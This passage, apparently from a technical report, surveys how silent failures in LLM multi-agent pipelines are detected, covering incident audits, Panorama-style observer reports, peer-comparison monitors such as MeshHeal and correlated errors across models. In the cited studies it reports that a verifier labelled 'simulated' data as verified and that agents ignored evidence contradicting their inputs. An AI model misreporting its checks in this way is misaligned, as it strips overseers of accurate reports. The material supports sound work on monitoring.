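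Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks in place before each one could have prevented it. They could not have prevented any of the 15, although they could have given a partial warning in two cases. This result is nearly as circular as the one for tests, because an incident that the checks had prevented would not be on the list. The reason for the misses is more informative. In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of failure, so running the same checks more often would not have helped.

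The checks did better against repeat failures. For 13 of the 15 incidents, Wu judged that the guards added afterwards were at least half effective at blocking another failure of the same kind. Wu calls such an audit a "regression engine", meaning that it stops known failures from returning but does not predict new ones. The people who wrote the guards also judged their effectiveness, and had only weeks to see whether that judgement was right.

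Wu fixed a script that used a software library without first loading it, but had no guard against the same mistake elsewhere. Two days later, an automated editing tool introduced it into eight other scripts. Each one raised an error during a validation check, but a safety wrapper caught the error and skipped the check. By the end of the study, Wu had turned 14 lessons from failures like this into programs that scan all of the code, and had recorded no repeats of the failures they covered.

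### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Most of the postmortems divide the cause of an incident into three parts. The trigger is the event that starts it, the amplifier is the flaw that lets the problem spread, and the concealer is whatever stops people from noticing. In the platform crisis, the trigger was the invalid character, the amplifier was the logging function that printed errors among the results, and the fluent digest then acted as a concealer.

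The empty verdicts in the security pipeline can be broken down in much the same way. A machine went down, the backup model gave an unusable reply to every alert after that, and the next program treated an empty verdict as nothing to report.

Wu defends the scheme on practical grounds. The possible triggers are endless, since there will always be another malformed character on the web. Amplifiers and concealers are part of the system's design, so there are fewer of them and its engineers can remove them. If Wu had only deleted the bad character, any other error in the first stage could still have reached the digest. Wu reports that failures recurred only after repairs that dealt with the trigger alone.

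Nearly every incident had a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer, but this is weaker evidence for the scheme than it seems. Wu's postmortem template required writers to name all three, and an incident without a concealer would not have stayed silent long enough to qualify. The scheme is still useful as a list of questions to ask after a failure, whether or not failures naturally divide this way.

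### Are there other records like this one?

No other published record from 2025 or 2026 appears to do the same for another agent system, listing its silent failures one by one with how long each lasted and who found it. The nearest is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, which explains why users of its coding agent had been complaining that it had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

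| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how long the model thinks | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

The first was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic had announced to users, so it was hardly a silent failure. The second was a silent failure in software that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, to save money and time. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, and the agent worked with less and less record of why it was doing what it did. It seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The instruction to write less had also passed weeks of internal testing.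 Only a broader evaluation, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to identify and fix the problems, which agrees with Wu's main finding. An unrelated display change hid the deletion bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Wu could act on a single remark about a shallow digest, but Anthropic had a great many users and at first could not tell their reports apart from the normal variation in feedback.

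Silent failures sometimes show up as unusual patterns in a pipeline's output before a person notices them. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a pipeline that looked up clients and applied risk rules to them. The first step chose the wrong one of two nearly identical clients, and later steps fetched that client's profile and assessed it correctly. Each step passed its own validation, and the result was consistent but wrong. Unusual spikes in the pipeline's final decisions revealed the error after several days. Other failures in the paper took from one to several weeks to find. The paper does not name the systems or count the incidents, and some of them are recommendation systems rather than agents, so these delays can't be compared with Wu's.

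Larger collections draw on public records. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 36 incidents and found 19 in which no alert fired and an audit, a manual review or a complaint revealed the failure. The median time to detection across all 36 was 72 hours. But the sources are mostly court papers, regulators' files and news reports, which tend to cover cases of serious harm. One case, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, dates from 1999 and contains no language model.

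*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 incidents from two public repositories. The reports seldom recorded details consistently enough to compare, such as whether an agent needed approval or was running in the background. A digest that misleads one reader is also unlikely to make the news. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) refers to more than 100,000 interactions in live use, but its breakdown of failures gives percentages by type and doesn't include how long they lasted or who found them, so it can't be compared with Wu's on those points.

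All of these records depend on somebody having noticed the failure. In a laboratory, researchers can avoid this limitation by inspecting results that have already passed. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks on 150 programming tasks that involved security weaknesses. The researchers checked the resulting code with a security scanner and a scoring rule for risky patterns, then reviewed by hand whatever these flagged. In 170 of 1,030 runs, or about 17%, the code passed the available functional tests but still contained a vulnerability. Some of the frameworks included a reviewer agent, which did not stop the confirmed failures. Every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems. To measure a similar rate in a live system, somebody would have to review a sample of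 the output that nobody had complained about.

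## Can agents report on the agents whose output they use?

In Wu's system, a person reading the output as a user found most of the silent failures. But in a pipeline, other agents and programs use an output long before a person does, and any of them might notice that something is wrong. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes Panorama, a detector for ordinary distributed systems that applies this idea by making each component report on the components it calls.

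### Errors that programs handle but don't report

When a component fails, the components that call it usually get errors or timeouts. While the lead ZooKeeper server was stuck, requests from a database that relied on ZooKeeper timed out, and other ZooKeeper servers got errors when they asked the leader for a copy of its data. The failure detector never received this evidence.

A caller that gets an error typically retries, uses an older result, resets itself or exits. It may also write a line in its own log, but engineers usually compare logs only after an outage has begun. Huang and colleagues suspect that callers handle errors this way partly because programmers learn, as good practice, to keep each component's problems inside that component. Many callers also have no convenient way to report a problem with another component.

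Wu found a similar flaw in the assistant's own audit. A summary function counted checks that returned "fail" but ignored those that crashed and returned "error". Many checks had crashed, yet the audit reported that every rule held.

Panorama adds the missing reports automatically. Before the system goes live, an analysis tool works through the source code:

1. It finds the places where one process or thread calls another.
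2. At each place, it identifies the caller, which becomes the observer, and the component it calls, which becomes the subject.
3. It finds the code that runs when the call goes wrong and inserts an instruction to send a report. This covers timeouts and other exceptions, as well as replies that the caller rejects because, say, a field is missing.
4. It also inserts reports of success, merging those that sit close together so that they don't slow the program.

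To avoid blaming the wrong component, the tool inserts nothing when an error could have come from either the caller's own data or the reply. Engineers still have to specify which functions cross from one component to another. This took one of the researchers about a day and a half for HDFS, a widely used file storage system.

Each report names the observer and the subject and gives the time, the context and a status. The context is what the observer was doing, such as reading a copy of the leader's data. The status can be healthy, dead, pending or one of several degrees of unhealthy. A small Panorama process beside each component stores the reports, exchanges them with other Panorama processes that deal with the same subject, and discards old ones.

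### From reports to a verdict

Huang and colleagues designed Panorama to judge a component's health by a majority vote over recent reports. If it used only the latest report, a component with an intermittent fault would look healthy whenever the last call happened to work. If it treated any recent complaint as proof of failure, one observer with a bad network connection could make every component it called look failed.

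For each observer and context, Panorama reads the reports from newest to oldest. Once it finds a status that differs from the newer ones, it reads only a few more reports, so that recent evidence counts for more. It marks the observer's summary as unhealthy if the newest report is unhealthy or if at most half of the reports it counted are healthy. Panorama then takes a simple majority vote across all observers' summaries, separately for each context.

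Suppose that servers A, B and C report on a leader, and that Panorama stops reading after two reports that differ from the newest one. The reports on writing data might look like this:

| Observer | Reports, newest first | Reports counted | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | bad, bad, good, good, good | bad, bad, good, good | Unhealthy, because the newest is bad |
| B | good, bad, bad, good, good | good, bad, bad | Unhealthy, because only one of three is good |
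| C | good, good, good, good | all four | Healthy |

Two of the three summaries are unhealthy, so the verdict for writing is unhealthy. If all three servers report only successful reads, the verdict for reading is healthy, and an engineer knows to investigate how the leader handles writes.

The result here depends on Panorama's limit on how far back it looks. If Panorama had counted all five of B's reports, three would have been good, B's summary would have been healthy, and the leader would have passed by two votes to one.

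### Fifteen gray failures

Huang and colleagues reproduced 15 gray failures that had disrupted real deployments of ZooKeeper, HDFS and the databases Cassandra and HBase. Panorama detected all 15, each in 0.2 to 7 seconds. The systems' built-in detectors and two detectors from earlier research together caught one failure within the 300 seconds allowed. Cassandra's built-in detector caught it after 86 seconds, when the partial fault had already become a complete one.

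Adding Panorama increased each system's request latency and reduced its throughput by less than 3% each. False alarms were rare. In 25 hours of normal ZooKeeper operation, Panorama produced 797,219 verdicts, of which 705 were unhealthy, all in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting.

The test suited the method because each failure had caused severe disruption, such as every write request failing, so callers had plenty of errors to report. At least one of the 15 failures also seems to be an incident that an early version of Panorama missed and that led the researchers to redesign it.

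The vote can also give the wrong result when many of the observers have problems themselves. When one overloaded server wrongly reported a healthy leader as unhealthy, the other servers outvoted it. But when many servers were overloaded, their wrong reports formed a majority, and Panorama judged the leader unhealthy.

### Why a queue looks healthy

In the incident that the early version missed, corrupted data gave ZooKeeper a false length for a piece of text. ZooKeeper tried to reserve that much memory and failed, and the thread that processed requests stopped. The rest of the program kept running and sending heartbeats.

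Panorama did not detect the failure because the thread that passed on requests put each one in a queue without waiting for it to be processed. Each time a request entered the queue, Panorama recorded a success for the processing thread, though this showed only that the queue had room. By default, the queue could hold about two billion requests, so it was unlikely to fill up and cause an error.

The pending status solves this problem. When a caller hands over a request, Panorama records the interaction as pending and changes it to healthy only when there is evidence that the work was completed. If too many requests stay pending, Panorama treats the subject as unhealthy. This also catches a component that accepts a call and never returns from it.

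Agent pipelines also use queues. When an orchestrator receives "task accepted", something has taken the message, but an agent may not have started work. A pending status would expose an agent that never replied, but not one that replied with a false summary, because the reply would complete the interaction and change the status to healthy.

Whether an agent has an error to report depends heavily on what went wrong. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed and damaged messages between agents in an experiment of more than 29,000 runs. Of the 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure. That figure rose to 76.2% when the fault removed part of a message's content and left the rest readable. Panorama's approach could help with many communication faults, but it would have little evidence to use when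 an incomplete message looked normal.

### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

For Panorama's idea to work on wrong answers, a receiving agent would need some evidence that its input was wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from public collections. Most of the runs were attempts to answer questions by searching the web, reading files or writing code. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the failure, then checked whether anything in the trace contradicted it before the run failed.

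| Finding | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed runs examined | 95 |
| Evidence against the error was already in the run | 68 (72%) |
| An agent had the evidence but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on the evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem | 29 (31%) |
| A response fully removed the wrong belief or data | 0 |

In 60 of the 68 runs with contradicting evidence (88%), an agent had that evidence and did nothing about it. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

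Of the 29 flags, 17 came from the agent that had made the error or from its orchestrator, nine from a tool or verifier, and only three from another agent. In a further 14 runs, an agent expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", and nobody followed it up. Agents in these runs therefore very rarely reported problems in one another's output, although there were plenty to report.

When a system did respond to a problem, it usually made a new plan or tried again. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind the failed action, so the same problem recurred in another form.

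The zero in the table is less striking than it looks because Wang and colleagues recorded only errors whose consequences reached the final failure, which excluded any error the agents had fully corrected. In some of these runs, agents did repair errors before a different one caused the failure. The study also included no successful runs, so it can't show how often agents catch mistakes in general, or how often a run contains stray evidence against a true claim, which would cause false alarms.

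Claude annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one in full. It filled in 38 fields, following written rules that Wang and colleagues had revised after a trial on 20 runs. A program checked each record's format, and Claude had to cite a place in the trace for every claim about a step. Claude rated its confidence as high for 38 records, medium for 55 and low for two.

For 88 runs, a human label also marked the step that decided the failure. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label in 52 runs, or 59%. The two needn't match exactly, since a false belief can enter a plan well before an agent acts on it. But the comparison tests only where the error began. No person independently checked a sample of the judgements about unused evidence, so the 72% and 88% rest on one model's reading.

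### An answer that no agent produced

One of the study's findings doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. Magentic-One is a multi-agent system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. In 26 of its 58 runs in one collection, the content filter of the orchestrator's model provider rejected a request, and the resulting error, an ordinary status 400, stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those runs, the program running the experiment then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

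Wang and colleagues found these cases by searching the raw text of all the runs for the crash. The collection's labellers had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25 cases, most often the web browser. The final answer alone gave no sign that the orchestrator had crashed.

Panorama's original method suits this failure very well. The rejected request was an explicit error, and the calling program handled it without reporting it. Reporting code added at that call would have exposed all 25 cases, without anyone having to judge whether the answer was right.

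### What an agent's report could contain

For other wrong answers, a report would have to include more information. The table below is a proposal based on a pipeline Pandey describes, which looked up the wrong one of two nearly identical clients. The details of the agent's report are invented.

| Field | Report from a ZooKeeper server | Proposed report from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | A server that follows the leader | The agent that applies the risk rules |
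| Subject | The leader | The agent that looked up the client |
| Context | Reading a copy of the leader's data | Matching the client to the original request |
| Status | Unhealthy | Disputed |
| Time | When the error occurred | When the agent found the conflict |
| Disputed claim | Not needed | This profile belongs to the client in the request |
| Evidence | The error itself | The request and the profile give different dates of birth |
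| Sources read | Not needed | The original request and the profile |

The observer can write such a report only if it has the original request. In 10 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the problem began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task. The team could then check its work against the task it had received and find nothing wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that restoring lost evidence worked only when agents could still get it by a route the fault hadn't affected.

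Panorama's vote would also need to change. It counts each successful call as evidence of health, which makes sense when a broken component usually causes errors. Suppose four agents use a false summary. Three accept it without checking, and the fourth finds a contradiction. If acceptance counts as a healthy report, the summary passes by three votes to one. Agents would therefore need a separate status for output they used but did not check, and the vote would have to ignore reports with that status.

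Often a vote would be impossible because only one agent uses a given output. Judging the agent as a whole could also mislead, since an agent that is right on 99 tasks can still be wrong on the hundredth. The dispute has to stay linked to the particular claim, so that the pipeline can tell every agent that relied on it to drop it.

Existing systems contain parts of this design:

- *B2G-Agent* (2026), which connects buildings with the power grid, has a reviewer agent that records the responsible agent, the wrong output and the correction after a confirmed failure. The reviewer consults these records when it handles similar cases later.
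- *StateRAG* (2026), a system for answering questions from documents, returns a rejected update to the agent that produced it, with the field at fault and what the system required. Fixed rules make the decision. They can find that an agent linked a passage to the wrong search, but they don't judge whether the passage is true.
- *AGNT2* (2026), a design for a network in which agents pay one another, lets a customer dispute work that has the right format but the wrong meaning.
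- *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, from 2025, lets each agent challenge the others' outputs and adds an inspector that corrects messages. Together these recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that the researchers had planted.

None of these appears to judge an agent by combining reports from whichever agents use its output. *MeshHeal* comes closer, since it infers an agent's health from other agents' reviews, but it relies on quality scores rather than reports of specific contradictions.

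Giving agents a way to report problems would help in at least some cases. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents contradictory instructions, such as to take 10% off orders over $100 but never discount more than $5. Some agents recognised the conflict but had no way to ask anyone about it.

### Would the receiving agent notice?

An exception signals that a call has failed, but no comparable signal marks a false sentence in another agent's output. The receiving agent has to judge what its input means, and may accept the false sentence as true.

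*MAS-FIRE* tests this by planting faults in three multi-agent systems, each run with two models, GPT-5 and the weaker DeepSeek-V3. Of the tasks each system could solve normally, Jia and colleagues measured the share it still solved with a fault present, which they call the robustness score.

Their best-known result comes from one of the systems, Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has a judge agent that checks the answers. Jia and colleagues instructed the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally, then introduced errors into that agent's reasoning. The system kept only 6.32% of its successes with GPT-5 but 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 mostly obeyed the instruction while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and challenged the errors. The result shows how well each model followed a bad instruction, not how far either would trust another agent without being told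 to.

In a more relevant test, Jia and colleagues inserted false information into MetaGPT, a system whose agents write software in a fixed sequence of roles, without ordering the agents to trust it. MetaGPT still solved 45.34% of the tasks it could normally solve with GPT-5, and 23.29% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 did better by comparing what it received with the original task, which MetaGPT keeps in a shared store of messages. The score doesn't separate agents that believed the false information from agents that noticed it but couldn't repair the damage.

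Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured belief more directly in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They gave an agent a question with evidence, such as text passages or a database layout, and recorded whether it could answer correctly alone. They then showed it another agent's answer as well. Of the 2,667 questions that agents could answer alone, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after seeing the message. In the worst combination of model and test, the figure was 32%. Some messages were correct, so the rate for wrong messages alone is probably higher than 11.1%.

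The agents weren't just becoming confused. In 77 of 82 cases that Gong and colleagues examined, or 94%, the agent had adopted the other agent's specific wrong answer. Several obvious remedies failed:

- Labelling the message as unverified tool output made no measurable difference where the sample was large enough to tell.
- Telling the agent to put its own evidence first did not reduce the problem.
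- Letting the agent answer before it saw the message did not protect its correct answers either.

Telling the agent exactly where the error was helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help. These results support including the disputed claim and the evidence in a report. However, the researchers already knew where the errors were, and a real observer would have to find them.

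False reports would also do harm, because messages from other agents are often useful. On a test of writing database queries, removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, while removing a correct one lowered it by about 21. If a fraction *p* of a detector's alarms are correct, removing the messages it flags raises accuracy only when 10.9*p* is greater than 21(1−*p*), which requires *p* to be at least about 66%. On one set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the threshold was about 94%, though that estimate rests on only 16 questions with wrong messages.

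Most of these experiments used models well behind the best ones of late 2026, and newer models don't always trust too much. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models in 324 simulated collaborations, in which each model chose whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of them. The other six often checked too much. In 32 situations where checking wasn't worthwhile, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26.

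However, Chu and Huang told the models the rules governing their partners' performance and gave them feedback showing whether work had succeeded. Their test measures how well a model uses evidence about a partner, but an agent that receives a fluent, false summary must first find evidence that the summary is wrong.

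## Can comparing agents with their peers expose a degraded one?

An agent that receives a false summary often has no evidence that it is false. But if several agents do the same kind of work, a monitor can compare their records and look for one that does persistently worse than the rest, instead of judging each output in isolation. Engineers developed this kind of peer comparison to find fail-slow machines, and *MeshHeal* applies it to agents.

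### Why a fixed limit fails

The simplest way to find a slow disk is to set a limit on its response time. *Perseus* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes trying this in the data centres of Alibaba, a Chinese cloud provider. With a limit of 45 microseconds per write, one solid-state drive set off three alarms in just over ten minutes, each time because it was handling more data than usual. A higher limit would have prevented these alarms but missed moderately slow drives.

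Comparing similar machines under similar load helps distinguish a fault from a busy period, because a busy period slows all of them and a fault usually slows only one.

*IASO* (Panda, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that uses peer comparison in Nutanix customers' storage clusters. A cluster runs several copies of each service, such as the database Cassandra, and each copy scores the others from 1 (healthy) to 100. The scores are based on timeouts, which the services already count. IASO divides timeouts by responses so that a copy doesn't score worse just because it handles more requests.

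Even when a fault was constant, timeouts came in bursts, and scores based directly on them jumped up and down. IASO therefore raises scores quickly and lowers them slowly:

1. Every five seconds, each copy works out what fraction of a peer's responses timed out.
2. If the fraction is 10% or more, the peer's score doubles. A smaller fraction raises it by proportionally less, so 1% adds a tenth.
3. If nothing timed out, the score falls by about four points. A peer needs two minutes without a timeout to get from 100 back to 1.
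4. A central server takes the 30th percentile of each copy's scores over ten minutes, which is high only if about 70% of them were high.
5. A clustering algorithm groups copies with similar scores and marks any that lies far from the rest.

IASO acts on only one copy at a time, since wrongly disabling several healthy copies could do more damage than one slow copy. By default, it restarts the copy and removes any leadership role it holds.

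Over seven months in 2017, IASO found 232 confirmed incidents on 39,000 machines and raised nine confirmed false alarms. In another 41 cases, the problem had disappeared before engineers investigated. False alarms made up between 3% and 18% of all alerts, depending on how many of those 41 were real. Panda and colleagues had no systematic record of slow machines that IASO missed, but they knew of two full outages after its introduction, compared with more than 25 before.

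### Accounting for load

Lu and colleagues could not use IASO as it was because it required changes to Alibaba's customers' software. They first tried a simpler comparison, which flagged a drive if it was at least twice as slow as the median drive in the same machine for most of a five-minute period. Engineers spent two hours tuning this for a cluster of about 300 machines, but the same settings failed on another cluster that ran the same service on the same drive models.

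The final system, Perseus, models how a drive's response time depends on its load. For each machine, it plots the response times of all the drives against the amount of data they were handling, discards outliers and fits a curve. The limit is the upper edge of the normal range around that curve, so it is higher for a busy drive than for an idle one. Perseus then gives each drive a risk score based on how far and how long it exceeded the limit, and engineers inspect the drives with the highest scores.

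Lu and colleagues compared the methods on 41,000 drives, of which 315 were known to be slow. Precision is the share of flagged drives that were slow, and recall is the share of slow drives that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits chosen by engineers | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Limits calculated from the drives' statistics | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| A multiple of the median for drives in the same machine | 0.98 | 0.57 |
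| Perseus | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The recall of 1.00 is limited evidence, because Perseus itself had found 304 of the 315 known slow drives. Any slow drive that every method missed would have counted as healthy. The precision is better evidence, because engineers or manufacturers verified each slow drive.

Simple peer comparison did only slightly better than the calculated limits. Adjusting for load was not enough on its own either, because Perseus's recall fell to 0.51 when Lu and colleagues left out its outlier-removal step. Comparing agents raises a similar problem, since an agent that gets the hardest tasks will look worse than its peers even if nothing is wrong with it.

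### Scoring an agent against its peers

*MeshHeal* controls for difficulty by comparing agents only on the same type of task and the same ability, such as geometry problems that require calculation. It looks for a lasting decline rather than a single wrong answer.

Every output gets a review before another agent can use it:

1. An agent that has the relevant ability, and that the system considers normal, scores the output from 0 to 1 in three separate calls. The median is the initial score.
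2. If the score is 0.40 or lower, if the three scores disagree strongly, or if the author is already under suspicion, two reviewers form a committee. They score the output separately, exchange explanations and score it again. The average of their second scores becomes the final score.
3. If the final score is still 0.40 or lower, the reviewers write a correction, which replaces the output. The low score stays on the original author's record.

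The test for disagreement is very hard to meet because it requires a standard deviation of at least 0.55, and three scores between 0 and 1 can reach only about 0.58. To meet it, the reviewer must give almost 0 in one call and almost 1 in another.

A slower process uses the same scores to decide whether an agent has degraded. For each output, it calculates a shortfall, which is the average recent score of the agent's normal peers on that type of work minus the agent's own score. It then averages the agent's last eight shortfalls. Healthy agents vary more with some models than with others, so the system converts this average into a normalised score:

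*z* = (*x* − *m*) / max(*m* − *q*, 0.10)

Here *x* is the agent's average shortfall, *m* is the median of the same measure among its normal peers, and *q* is their 25th percentile. The difference *m* − *q* measures how much healthy agents vary. The formula uses the lower half of the range because an undetected degraded agent would stretch the upper half. The floor of 0.10 prevents a tiny difference from looking large when the peers are nearly identical.

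Suppose an agent has an average shortfall of 0.25, its peers have a median of 0.01, and their spread is below the floor. Then *z* = (0.25 − 0.01) / 0.10 = 2.4. The system responds to *z* as follows:

| Evidence | Agent's status |
|---|---|
| Fewer than three comparable scores | No change |
| *z* of 1.2 or more | Watched, so a committee reviews every output |
| *z* of 2 or more on two updates in a row | Isolated, so the agent gets no ordinary tasks |
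| *z* below 2 after a recovery probe | Watched |
| *z* below 1.2 on a later update | Normal |

The agent in the example becomes watched at once, and a second update at 2.4 isolates it.

After ten tasks, the system sends an isolated agent a recovery probe, which is an ordinary task that a committee reviews. The agent produces no other new work while isolated, so it would otherwise have no way to show that it had recovered. The probe has no known answer, so the result depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise good work.

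Because the detector averages an agent's shortfall across outputs, it would miss an agent that is usually right and occasionally badly wrong. Suppose an agent matches its peers on seven outputs and scores 0.8 below them on the eighth. Its average shortfall is 0.10, so with a peer median of zero, *z* is only 1 and the detector still classifies the agent as normal. Only the review of each output could catch its errors.

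### How well it worked, and how hard the test was

The main experiment used six agents, three for each ability a task required. They answered 252 questions while healthy and another 252 after two of them switched to a much weaker model. The researchers repeated this five times on each of three collections of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge questions.

With two agents degraded, MeshHeal answered 83.9% of questions correctly. Symphony, the best competing system, runs three plans in parallel and takes a vote. It answered 80.7% correctly and used more than twice as many tokens as MeshHeal. A system built with AutoGen did worst, at 42.4%, but one of its two degraded agents was the manager that handled all of its tasks.

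In a separate experiment, the two agents degraded and recovered at different times. The system isolated one after an average of 8 tasks and the other after about 12, with a range of 2 to 22. After the researchers restored the stronger model, each agent took about 45 tasks to return to normal, partly because good scores from occasional probes had to replace the bad ones in its average.

The researchers also compared the detector with a fixed threshold on an agent's own scores and with CUSUM, a statistical test that adds up small declines until the total crosses a limit. They used two pairs of models, each with a strong model for healthy agents and a weak one for degraded agents.

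| Detector | Model pair | Degraded agents missed | Healthy agents isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| CUSUM | GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Peer comparison | GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Fixed threshold | Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.2-1B | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| CUSUM | Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.2-1B | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
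| Peer comparison | Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.2-1B | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

Each comparison had only six agents, so this is weak evidence that peer comparison never makes mistakes. A threshold that worked perfectly with one pair of models isolated every healthy agent with the other pair, which is the problem Alibaba's engineers had with disks.

The degraded agents were very easy to recognise. In the main experiment, they ran a model with about one billion parameters, while the healthy agents ran one with about 120 billion. On a sample of reasoning questions, the small model was right about 20% of the time and the large one about 85%. Reviewers gave the degraded agents' outputs an average score of 0.08, compared with 0.89 for healthy agents. With that gap of about 0.81, *z* would settle around 8 if the floor applied, four times the threshold for isolation.

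A real decline may be much smaller. Anthropic instructed its coding agent to write less, which lowered performance by 3% on one evaluation. If that reduced review scores by about 0.03, *z* would be roughly 0.3, even if only one agent had received the instruction.

The reviewers also couldn't always correct the bad answers they recognised. Of the 32 wrong final answers that reached the correction step, they fixed 15. They changed one of 32 correct answers to a wrong one.

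Comparing agents with their peers requires several agents doing the same kind of work, which many pipelines don't have. Li and colleagues' question-answering pipeline had only one agent in each role, so no agent had a peer within it. An operator could compare search agents across many copies of the pipeline or run extra search agents, but would still need a way to sort the tasks by type. In MeshHeal's experiments, those labels came from the question collections.

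### When every agent gets worse

Peer comparison stops working if all the agents degrade together. An agent's shortfall is its peers' average score *p* minus its own score *s*. If a shared cause lowers every score by *d*, the shortfall becomes (*p* − *d*) − (*s* − *d*), which is still *p* − *s*. If all six agents fall from 0.89 to 0.30, every shortfall ends up near zero and the system isolates none of them.

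If every agent's scores dropped together, the peers' averages would still include older, higher scores for a short time, so every agent would have a large shortfall. But the formula subtracts the median shortfall, which would also rise, so *z* would stay low. The experiments never tested this case, since at most a third of the agents degraded in any of them. *MeshHeal* acknowledges that the method relies on the normal neighbours remaining representative of healthy performance.

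This is a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly independent components fail for the same reason. It also happens in storage systems. In ZooKeeper, all writes pass through the lead server, so a slow network card on that server slows every follower equally and no server stands out. Panda and colleagues solved this by having the servers send test messages directly to one another, so IASO could use evidence that did not pass through the leader.

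Lu and colleagues warn that Perseus may miss a fault in a part that all the drives in a machine share, such as the card that connects them. But Perseus can detect a shared cause if it affects some drives more than others. For example, a scheduling bug slowed 216 drives in two clusters. It mainly affected the two lowest-numbered drives in each machine, so Perseus could compare them with the other ten.

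Choosing peers involves a trade-off. Lu and colleagues compared drives within one machine because drives elsewhere, even in the same cluster, could behave very differently. But drives in one machine also share more parts that can fail. Agents that run the same model with the same instructions are also the easiest to compare and the most likely to go wrong together. If they all receive a bad instruction or a worse version of the model, comparing them won't reveal the problem. Agents can also become alike by copying one another, for example when cheating spreads through a group.

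A fixed limit works poorly as the main detector, but it is useful here because an average score of 0.30 is low however the other agents perform. Lu and colleagues kept fixed limits as a backup for similar reasons. The review step would also send most such outputs to a committee. Both safeguards depend on reviewers still being able to recognise bad work. If the reviewers run the same faulty model as the agents they review, they may give a wrong answer a score of 0.89.

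### Do different models make different mistakes?

Agents that use models from different companies may still fail on the same inputs. Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail on different inputs, so that a majority vote would hide each program's errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. In a million tests, each version was highly reliable, but several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if failures were independent.

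Language models show the same tendency. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

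Random choice is a low baseline for how often two agents give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But whatever the reason for a shared wrong answer, a monitor that compares the agents has no disagreement to detect.

Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models. They compared only models from different developers and used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy.

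Those two studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 newer models from 21 providers on mathematics problems with open answers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.3%, so it understated how often the whole group failed. If the models gave different wrong answers, a monitor could still have noticed the disagreement, but no vote or other way of choosing among their answers could have produced a correct one.

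### What a mixture of models buys

A mixture helps, though by less than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many fully independent judges would provide as much information as the nine models, using a standard formula from survey statistics:

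effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

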